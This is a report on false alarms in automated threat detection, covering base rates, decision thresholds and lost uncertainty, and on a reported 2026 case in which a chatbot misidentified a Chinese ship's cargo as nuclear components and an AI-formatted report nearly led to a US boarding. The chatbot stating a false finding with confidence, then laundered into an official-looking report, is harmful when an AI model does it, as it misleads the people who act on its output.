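# False Positives in Automated Threat Detection and How They Reach Operational Decisions

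## How false alarms arise and how they become decisions

Automated threat detection uses software to pick out the few dangerous items in a large, mostly harmless stream. Customs agencies apply it to shipping containers, navies to radar tracks and satellite images, police forces to camera and microphone feeds, and companies to their network traffic. The software issues alerts, each of which marks a particular ship, container, person or connection as a threat. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert where there is no threat.

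Most false alarms waste a few minutes of someone's time, but some influence operational decisions. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report, produced with AI, that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). For a false alarm to get that far, a detector has to make an error and a series of people have to pass it on. The detector's part is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which surprises nearly everyone at first.

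### Counting a detector's mistakes

An item either is a threat or is not, and a detector either raises an alert or stays silent. That leaves four possible outcomes:

- a true positive, where the detector flags a real threat;
- a false positive, where it flags something harmless;
- a false negative, or miss, where a real threat passes without an alert;
- a true negative, where something harmless passes without an alert.

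Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are real threats, which does not depend on the detector. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct.

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a system flags, but people confuse it with the share of alerts that are wrong. A system with a 1% rate flags 1 harmless item in 100, so if harmless items vastly outnumber threats, most of its alerts can still be false. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a review for managers of US defence and homeland security programmes, traces a long-running disagreement between developers and operators to the difference between these measures. Developers judge a system by its sensitivity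 and false-positive rate, which they measure in tests, while operators judge it by its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Both groups can therefore be right when developers call a system excellent and operators call it useless.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, ties the four quantities together:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

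The numerator is the share of all items that are threats and set off an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are harmless but set off an alert.

Most buyers would be happy with a detector that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it screens 10,000 vessels, of which 10 carry contraband, it flags 9 of the 10 smugglers and 1% of the 9,990 honest ships, which is about 100. Only 9 of the 109 alerts are correct, a precision of about 8%.

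If the base rate were ten times higher, so that 100 of the 10,000 vessels carried contraband, the same detector would catch 90 smugglers and flag 99 honest ships. Its precision would rise from about 8% to about 48%. Improving the sensitivity helps far less. At the original base rate, a detector that caught all ten smugglers would still have a precision of only 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only one of the 9,990 honest ships, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

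It is sometimes easier to think in odds. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the method doctors learn, which is to multiply the odds before a test by the test's likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. For an alert, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90. The odds that a given ship is smuggling are 1 to 999 before the alert and 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, after it. The alert is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that smuggling is still unlikely.

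Cazares works through an air-cargo screener with slightly worse figures and a base rate of about 1%. It flags 90 of 100 parcels with explosives and 500 of 10,000 without, for a precision of 15%. However, only 10 of the 9,510 parcels it passes contain explosives, so low precision alone is a poor reason to scrap a detector. An alert from such a screener justifies checking the parcel again, even though the parcel probably doesn't contain explosives.

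Nobody knows the base rate of threats in the field, so Cazares suggests that managers estimate it roughly from historical data or intelligence tips. Tests can also overstate a system's precision. Testers often need many threats to measure sensitivity, so they may make half the test set threats. The vessel detector would have a precision of 99% on such a set, but only 8% in operation. Cazares recommends this half-and-half test as an inexpensive design, provided that the tester then recalculates precision with the base rate expected in operation.

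Some detectors also have no fixed list of items to classify. A radar sweeping the open sea, or a sensor searching a road for buried bombs, must first find something in a continuous stream of data and then classify it. Engineers can't meaningfully count the places where there was no threat and no alarm, so they can't calculate a false-positive rate in the strict sense. Instead, they count false alarms per hour, per kilometre or per square kilometre. Cazares notes that defence documents use the terms for this count, for the false-positive rate and for precision interchangeably, so a quoted "false alarm rate" needs checking before it is used in a formula.

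### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors compute a score first. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert, and someone has to choose it. A lower threshold catches more threats and flags more harmless items, and it usually reduces precision as well. No setting improves everything at once. Suppose that the vessel detector has three settings:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Smugglers caught | Smugglers missed | False alerts | Precision |
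| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100% | 5% | 10 | 0 | about 500 | 2% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 4 | about 10 | 38% |

Moving from the low setting to the middle one lets one more smuggler through and spares 400 honest ships a false alert. Moving from the middle to the high setting lets three more smugglers through and spares only 90 more honest ships. The middle setting is therefore the best of the three if a miss is between 30 and 400 times as bad as a false alert. Below that range the high setting is best, and above it the low setting is. Choosing a setting therefore requires a judgement about how bad each mistake is, as well as the statistics in the table.

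The same reasoning applies to a person who has one alert in hand and must decide whether to act. Let $p$ be the probability that the item is a threat, on all the evidence so far. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a wrongful action and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Acting goes wrong only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. Holding back goes wrong only if the item is a threat, at an expected cost of $p \times C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when $p \times C_{FN}$ exceeds $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$, and rearranging gives the rule:

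$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a wrongful action are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to one quarter, which is the example in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023). If a miss is only half as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses that setting in work on allocating donor kidneys. The rule has been familiar in medicine since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer proposed it for deciding when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis.

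Acting on a probable false alarm can therefore be rational. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. A high share of false alarms may mean that misses are very harmful, so it doesn't by itself show that someone set the threshold badly.

$C_{FP}$ is the cost of acting against a harmless ship minus the cost of leaving it alone. $C_{FN}$ is the cost of letting a real threat go minus the cost of acting against it. Elkan warns that people mistakenly measure different entries from different baselines. A well-known data set on German loan applicants came with a cost table that assigned 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, even though the bank has the same money after either refusal. A navy could make the same mistake by counting fuel and crew time for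 boardings that find nothing but not for boardings that find something.

Often nobody can quantify the harm from a miss or a wrongful action. For those cases, Nixon and colleagues reverse the rule, starting from the probability $p$ that the threat is real and calculating how many times worse a miss would have to be than a wrongful action to justify acting. This critical ratio is $(1-p)/p$. At a probability of 20%, a miss must be at least four times as bad. For the vessel alert at 8%, the ratio is about 11. An officer who can't quantify the harm of a diplomatic incident can still judge whether letting this cargo through would be eleven times as bad.

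### The same alert, three different actions

The rule has no single threshold for "acting on an alert", because $C_{FP}$ depends on what the action is. Suppose that letting the contraband through costs 100 units. A closer look at an honest ship, say by sending a drone past it, costs 2. Boarding an honest ship costs 50, counting the risk to both crews and the quarrel with its flag state. Firing on one costs 5,000. Against the alternative of doing nothing, the thresholds come out as follows:

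| Action | Cost if the ship is harmless | Probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer look | 2 | 2% |
| Boarding | 50 | 33% |
| Strike | 5,000 | 98% |

The 8% alert justifies a closer look but falls well short of justifying a boarding. If the drone then films crates that match a known smuggling pattern, and the probability rises to 50%, a boarding is justified but a strike is still far from justified. With the tenfold higher base rate from the earlier example, the alert alone would give a probability of 48%, which is enough for a boarding. The numbers are invented, but almost any realistic choice would put the three actions in the same order. Doctors reason the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy, for which they want near certainty.

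The table overstates the case for a strike because it counts a full 100-unit loss for holding fire on a real smuggler, as if the ship would then go free. If a boarding could still stop the cargo, holding fire would lose very little, so $C_{FN}$ would be smaller and the threshold for striking even closer to certainty.

Being able to check first also changes when an officer should board. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyses a choice between dismissing a case, sending it to manual review and acting on it automatically, where review has a fixed cost and never errs. With the costs above and a reliable check that costs 2 units, the best policy is to dismiss below 2%, check between 2% and 96%, and board without checking above 96%. The 33% threshold was right for an officer who had to board or do nothing, but with this check available, boarding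 immediately at 50% is a mistake. Checking is no longer worthwhile once it costs about 33 units or more, whatever the probability.

Checks can be wrong, and medicine has worked out when an imperfect one is still worth doing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease before a test. Below the lower one, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. A test is worth doing only between them, where its result can change the decision. The same applies to a second look at a ship. A drone flight isn't verification if the commander will board the ship whatever the drone films.

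Urgency lowers the probability of a threat at which it makes sense to act. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates of this threshold for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, derived from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, the probability of tuberculosis needed to justify treatment was about 80% if no test was available, and 97% to justify treating immediately if one was. For an unstable patient, the thresholds were 3.4% and 23%. A cargo ship three days from port resembles the stable patient, while an aircraft closing on a warship resembles the unstable one. The warship's crew may therefore have good reason to act on evidence that will quite often be wrong.

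People don't necessarily use the thresholds the formula gives them. For tuberculosis, calculations put the treatment threshold at around 2 to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20 to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians weigh the harm they cause more heavily than the harm they allow. Whether military officers do the same is an open question, and in a war they could easily fear missing a real threat more than acting on a false alarm.

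The cost rule also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes these decisions from those in which someone can take only a fixed number of actions. A patrol with two boarding teams and nine ships above the threshold should rank the ships and board the top two, so the relevant measure is precision among those two.

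Judging by the sources' arithmetic, the most troublesome assumption is arguably that a detector's score can be used as the probability the decision rule needs.

*Correction: the sentence above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph begins here.*

The rule needs a probability, but detectors produce scores. Elkan points out that naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, tends to rank cases correctly but give scores far too close to 0 or 1. Such scores are good enough for choosing which two ships to board, but they are a misleading measure of certainty. Even an accurate probability becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer trains a detector on a set in which half the ships are smugglers, and it gives a ship a 99% probability of being a smuggler, which is correct for that set. In traffic where 1 ship in 1,000 is a smuggler, the same evidence supports a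 probability of about 9%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, assuming that smugglers and honest ships each look the same as they did in training. An operator who sees "99%" on a screen cannot tell whether anyone has applied the correction.

### From the alert to the order

Several steps connect a detector to an armed boarding. A sensor or database supplies data, and software classifies the data and computes a score. A score above the threshold raises an alert. A person reviews the alert and writes a report, a commander gives an order based on the report, and a crew carries it out. In some systems one person performs several steps, and in the fastest systems software performs nearly all of them.

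Suppose that one of the hundred honest ships passes through this chain. A satellite image shows a shape on deck, and the classifier scores it at 0.91 for contraband. The threshold is 0.90, so the system issues the same alert it would for a score of 0.99. An analyst reviews it and writes that the vessel is "probably carrying contraband". A staff officer shortens this to "vessel carrying contraband" for a briefing slide. Although nobody has lied, the commander sees an 8% chance of contraband stated as fact.

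Uncertainty was lost along the way, first when the threshold turned a score into a yes and then when the officer cut the word "probably". The score also became a stated fact, in the same sentence form as facts that somebody had actually observed. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, describes the false cargo report of 2026 as also formatted like any other. The remedy is provenance, a record of which sources and tools produced a claim. Without it, the commander has no visible reason to ask how good the classifier is.

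Whether human review catches a false alarm depends on what the reviewer looks at. Verification means checking an alert against further evidence before acting on it. An analyst who studies the same satellite image as the software may see the same misleading shape, and a second analyst who only reads the first one's report has even less to go on. A correlated error is a mistake that a second check repeats because it shares data, method or assumptions with the first. If a review would have agreed with the alert whether or not the ship was smuggling, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 8%. A commander who hears that the software and two analysts agree may still count their conclusions as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three rest on the same image.

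An independent source is a much better check. Port records, a radio call to the master or the ship's own position broadcasts might contradict the image and give someone a reason to stop. But these sources take time to consult. The analyst can see the raw data, but the decision to board, where a mistake does the most harm, belongs to a commander who tends to see only a one-sentence summary.

### Too little trust and too much

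People who receive many false alarms can start to respond more slowly, less strongly or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. Cazares describes operators who delay their response, ignore the alarms or switch the system off and accept the risk. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence.

In the vessel example, an officer who receives an alert should believe there is about an 8% chance that the ship is smuggling. Officers with alert fatigue or automation bias don't weigh each case individually. Those with alert fatigue act as if the chance were zero. Dismissing all 109 alerts becomes a comfortable habit because it is correct 100 times, but it lets all nine detected smugglers through. Officers with automation bias act as if the chance were 100%, and would board 100 honest ships to stop those nine.

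Which failure appears probably depends largely on the setting. Someone who clears a long queue of alerts every shift quickly learns that most are false, but someone who receives a single, well-written report has not had that experience and may not know that a detector was involved. Raising the detector's threshold should ease fatigue, because reviewers see fewer alerts and each one is more likely to be right. But it also gives them more reason to trust the alerts that remain, including the false ones.

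## The false cargo report that nearly led to boarding a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, officers across the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong. An analyst had produced it with a chatbot, and the officers who read it had no obvious way of knowing that. Lillis and Cohen first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous people familiar with it.

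### From the manifest to the boarding party

US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had issued intelligence reporting about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about that reporting. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN's text closely, the chatbot combined open-source intelligence (publicly available information) with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals). It identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

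The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The military made plans to intercept the ship, armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. They stopped the operation, and The Maritime Executive reports that the ship continued its voyage.

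Formatting the chatbot's answer as a report may have mattered as much as the error in it. The analyst had read the answer in a chat window and knew to be wary of it. Everyone after that saw a normal report and would likely assume a trained analyst had done the work. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a kind of laundering of authority.

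Formatting with AI can also add new mistakes. Microsoft researchers had leading models edit documents repeatedly, and after 20 rounds the models had corrupted 25% of the content on average, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Bubble and the Growing National Security Problem*, an article by a company that sells AI-assisted intelligence tools. A single formatting pass involves much less editing, and CNN's sources place the error in the first step, so formatting probably didn't cause it.

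### How solid the account is

CNN's sources don't all vouch for every detail. The passages of the article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show how many people stand behind each one:

| Detail | Sources |
| --- | --- |
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
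| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | one |

Dozens of outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions, so they have neither confirmed nor denied the account. Four sources are decent support for the outline, but the claim that the incident almost started a war is one person's judgement. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the public evidence can't settle whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

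Some retellings also made the story more definite. Ynetnews attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The subheading of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* uses the phrase "nuclear arms on board", whereas CNN wrote of components.

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, and nobody has published its name or the date. TechRadar says it is not known what checks the report went through before release, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. The Maritime Executive says the analyst missed the error, which seems more likely, since few people would knowingly send out a false report of this kind.

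It is also not known which chatbot the analyst used. CNN could not tell whether it was a commercial product or a government one, and a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". One candidate is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promoted it for deep research and formatting documents, which is roughly what the analyst did, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it isn't clear whether the analyst used it. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists deals with several other suppliers.

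The accounts differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence. In most of them, the chatbot itself combined public information with signals intelligence from government holdings. That would require a connection to classified databases, which points to a government system. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* instead reports that the analyst entered both kinds of information. In that case it could have been almost any chatbot, and if it was a public one, the analyst also put secrets into a commercial product.

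The most important gap is probably who caught the error and why they looked, since CNN's sources say only that officials "dug deeper". If a review required before every boarding sent someone back to the manifest, a safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer was simply curious, the military was lucky. These possibilities call for quite different remedies.

### A false positive with no detector behind it

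Unlike a customs scanner or a ship classifier, the analyst's chatbot had no threshold and no error rate that testers could measure. It answered in prose and, as far as anyone has reported, gave no number with the answer. Nobody had set the level of confidence required for an alarm about nuclear weapons, and the people who read the report couldn't have calculated the probability that it was right.

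We can still estimate how accurate the chatbot would have needed to be. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the ships analysts ask about carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot recognises 90% of those. Under the invented costs used earlier for boarding a contraband ship, boarding required a probability of about 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Reaching that threshold from odds of 1 to 999 takes a likelihood ratio of about 500. The false-positive rate would therefore have to be below 0.9/500, or 0.18%, so the chatbot could wrongly report nuclear components on fewer than 2 in 1,000 harmless ships.

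Boarding a Chinese ship in wartime would do far more harm than boarding an ordinary smuggler, but so would letting nuclear components through, so the threshold could be above or below 33%. The base rate is also a guess. An analyst with good reason to suspect this ship would have started from higher odds and needed weaker evidence from the chatbot. But any answer used to support a boarding must meet some standard of reliability, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone had tested the chatbot against one.

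Someone could measure the chatbot's false alarm rate by asking it the same question about several hundred manifests whose cargo is known and counting the false alarms. To show a rate below 0.18% with any confidence, they would need well over a thousand manifests. The result would apply only to that model, that wording of the question and that kind of data. Analysts phrase their questions as they like and suppliers update their models, so a rate measured in spring might not hold in autumn, which makes a chatbot much harder to characterise than a fixed detector.

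Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when a tool is heavily used. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Suppose there were 20 million prompts, that one in 1,000 asked whether something was a threat, and that 1% of those got a false alarm in reply. That would be 200 false alarms. Most would not be passed on, because the person asking would recognize the mistake or lose interest, but an analyst would feel obliged to report one about nuclear weapons components.

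Most accounts call the mistake a hallucination, the usual term for AI output that sounds credible but is false. According to Perfil, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology listed hallucination among the risks of generative AI in 2024 and warned that such systems state false things with apparent confidence. The intelligence agencies also knew of the problem by then. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports in its headline that they thought generative AI should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend".

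But "hallucination" covers at least two errors, and CNN's wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material", fits both. The chatbot may have invented an item that appeared in none of its sources, in which case anyone who opened the manifest would have seen that it wasn't there. Or it may have drawn a bad conclusion from a real entry, since many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses. A reader who checked the manifest would then find the item listed as the report described it, and would need to know something about centrifuges to see the mistake.

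### What the rules on sourcing already required

People made the second kind of error long before chatbots existed. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were parts for uranium centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. After that and other failures over Iraq, Congress called for common standards of analysis, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directives. The 2015 versions of two of these directives are directly relevant to the cargo report.

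ICD 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain how uncertain a judgement is, distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions, and consider alternative explanations. The directive defines terms such as "likely" as probability ranges, in this case 55 to 80%. ICD 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite the sources behind an analytic product and describe what affects each source's reliability.

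An analyst who followed both would have told readers that the cargo's identity was an inference and explained how they had reached it. The analyst would also have discussed what else the goods might be and cited the intelligence on the manifest. "Methods" surely includes asking a chatbot, although the directive predates chatbots and doesn't mention them. The written rules therefore already called for most of the provenance that the officers were missing.

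Following the directives might not have been enough. They cover analytic products, while different rules apply to reports that merely pass on collected information. It isn't public which kind this report was, or whether it carried citations. More worryingly, an AI tool that fills in a standard template can also fill in the source descriptions and confidence statements, and these may look right even when they are wrong. Citations also help only if someone checks them. The directives require authors to show their sources, but they don't require a commander to have a second person open the manifest before aircraft take off.

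Several US officials told CNN that no single set of standards governs how the government verifies what AI tools produce. Different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, under different orders and safety standards. This is consistent with the directives, which say what a finished product must contain but leave each organisation to decide how its staff should check a chatbot's answer. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the Pentagon also has its own principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability would have helped here, but it is hard to see how anyone met that requirement.

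The Pentagon office in charge of those principles, chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI, had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. That count comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The near-boarding came within a few months of the count. A fully staffed office might not have caught one report from one analyst, but it could have produced a common rule on verification.

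### The case for moving fast

Hegseth had signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. The memo announcing it, quoted by Hindustan Times, called for giving all three million of the department's military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models, including on classified systems. The plan has seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot*. One is GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the military's term for finding and striking a target. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) cites the department's 1 May announcement of agreements to bring AI onto classified networks.

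The argument for adopting AI quickly is mainly about China. US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China was the most capable competitor in AI and meant to overtake the United States by 2030. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that slightly better models matter little in that contest, because armed forces take years to turn a new model into something useful in battle. On this view, the side that starts using AI widely and learns from it will win, and a military that waits for perfect safeguards will learn too late. Analysts also have more raw intelligence than they can read. A real shipment of nuclear components could easily go unnoticed because nobody had time to open the manifest, and the miss would go unreported in the news.

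That is a serious argument for letting analysts search with chatbots, but a much weaker one for not checking the results. Speed matters most when a target will be gone in minutes, and a cargo ship is slow. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this one was about to escape. An expert would have needed perhaps an hour or two to reread the intelligence on one manifest, far less effort than launching aircraft. The officials who eventually reread it still had time to stop the operation.

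The push for speed may also have made the error more likely. Intelligence veterans told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly, and that younger analysts were more willing to trust the tools, which is automation bias. CNN also quoted the remark that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." One source said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. A source familiar with current policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

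"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in the decision. As Chip.pl observes, people handled the cargo report at every stage. They asked the question, sent out the report, prepared the boarding and called it off. Only those who called off the boarding are known to have gone back to the evidence.

The Pentagon kept up its pace of AI adoption after the episode. In July 2026, one of its AI task forces built more than 20 custom AI agents for sailors at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and helped automate operational reporting and briefing preparation, IBTimes UK reports. These tools save time, and a routine supply report is very different from a claim about nuclear weapons. But they also increase the number of places where AI writes text in an official format.

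### Calls for an investigation

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators had asked for an inquiry within four days of CNN's story. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are their party's leading members on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to examine the cargo report and a strike in Minab, Iran. An AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in that strike. The senators also wanted the inspectors to check for other serious failures that hadn't been made public.

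The senators blamed policy as well as the tools. According to Gulf News, they criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 directive on AI in national security, and for a Pentagon strategy that in their view treats governance as an obstacle. They also complained of the department's "harassment" of a leading AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. They did not name the company in the letter, but Senator Mark Warner had made much the same complaint in February about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in his office's statement *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026).

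The senators wrote that good tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency whose analysts use AI could guarantee that, just as none could guarantee reports free of human error. Requiring someone to check the original evidence before anyone acts on a report would be easier to enforce, and it would have caught this error whether a chatbot or an analyst had made it.

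Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, also brought up the ship in a letter to President Trump about the use of chatbots, and asked for a briefing by 11 November. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* notes that the National Archives has told agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them in decisions. If the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers survive, investigators could probably use them to determine within a day which tool was used, who combined the sources, and whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry.

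As of early December 2026, there was no known public reply from the Pentagon to the senators and no known inspector-general inquiry into the ship. The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development have a legal duty to coordinate oversight of the Iran war, which they announced in USAID OIG's *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury*, so they may not need new authority to investigate. Congress may also press harder soon. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and will then have subpoena power, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

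## Detecting and classifying ships from satellites and radio signals

Nobody had measured how often the chatbot in the cargo case raised false alarms, but researchers have measured this for much of the software that picks suspicious ships out of satellite images and radio signals. This software typically finds objects in an image, matches them to the positions that ships broadcast, estimates each ship's type and size, and then scores its behaviour for risk. Errors carry over from one step to the next, and many errors in the early steps make a harmless object look more suspicious.

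To avoid collisions, ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A dark vessel is one that sensors detect but that is not broadcasting on AIS.

### Finding ships in an image

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they can't photograph ships at night or through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar can do both because it sends out radio waves and records the echoes. Ships return much stronger echoes than open water. In the free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar satellites, pixels are 10 metres apart, so a fishing boat appears as only a few bright dots.

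The traditional detector sets a brightness threshold from the statistics of the surrounding water, so that only a fixed share of sea pixels exceeds it by chance. That share has to be extremely small. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes images of about 700 million pixels that contain, on average, about 245 ships and other human-made objects. A detector that wrongly flagged one pixel in a million would add around 700 false objects to each image. Newer detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples what a ship looks like, but ships are just as rare in the images they search.

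Rocks, ragged coastlines and wind patterns on the water can look like ships on radar. *False Positive Vessel Detection Results*, from the satellite company Planet, lists waves, sea texture, islands, cloud and image artefacts as sources of false detections in optical images. *Optical Imagery*, a guide to the ship-monitoring platform Skylight, adds whitecaps and icebergs. Planet notes that the errors it lists usually get lower confidence scores. A higher threshold would remove many of them, but probably some small boats too. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps activity at sea, uses a second model instead. This model examines a small picture of each detected object and discards reefs, clouds and sea ice, according to Wei's *Optical Satellite Imagery*.

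The best-known public test of radar ship detectors is xView3, a 2021 competition run by Global Fishing Watch and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The organisers scored entries by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only when both are high.

| Task | Winning entry | Organisers' simple model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding any human-made object | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Finding objects within 2 km of shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
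| Telling ships from fixed structures | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Telling fishing boats from other ships | 0.84 | 0.39 |

If the winner's precision and sensitivity were equal, 23% of its detections would be false and it would miss 23% of the real objects. Near the shore, both figures would be 47%. Some of the detections counted as false may have been real, because the reference labels came from human labellers and AIS matches. The labellers could also mistake a rock for a boat.

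The newest published detectors score somewhat higher, but they were tested on different images, so the difference is not evidence of progress. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026), in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, report an F1 of 0.86 on a standard set of sharp radar images and 0.80 on their own small set of coarser images, which are closer to what Sentinel-1 provides. *VesselBench-800K* (2026) reports that detectors combining radar with optical images performed better overall than those using only one, but also produced some new false positives.

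An F1 score doesn't give a false-positive rate, but *Sea-Scan* (2026) reports one for a system that listens for ships through a seabed cable. The system detected 97.8% of 454 ship crossings and wrongly triggered on 9 of 454 stretches of noise, or 1.98%. Half of the test set was ship crossings. If a ship crossed in only 1 stretch out of 100, about 33% of the system's detections would be real ships, assuming the same detection and false-positive rates.

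The system's developers also ran it on 4,343 stretches of recording with no AIS broadcasts, and it flagged 42. At the measured false-positive rate, it would have been expected to flag about 86 by mistake alone. A manual review found ship-like tones in the flagged recordings, so some of the nine "false alarms" in the test may also have been dark vessels. Researchers who use AIS to determine where ships are will count a correct detection of a dark vessel as an error.

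### Matching a ship to its broadcast

A satellite records a ship at one moment, but the ship's AIS messages arrive before and after it, so software has to estimate where the ship was at that moment. At 15 knots a ship covers about 460 metres a minute, so after seven minutes without a message it could be more than 3 kilometres from its last reported position. In a busy strait, several other ships may be closer to that position than the ship itself.

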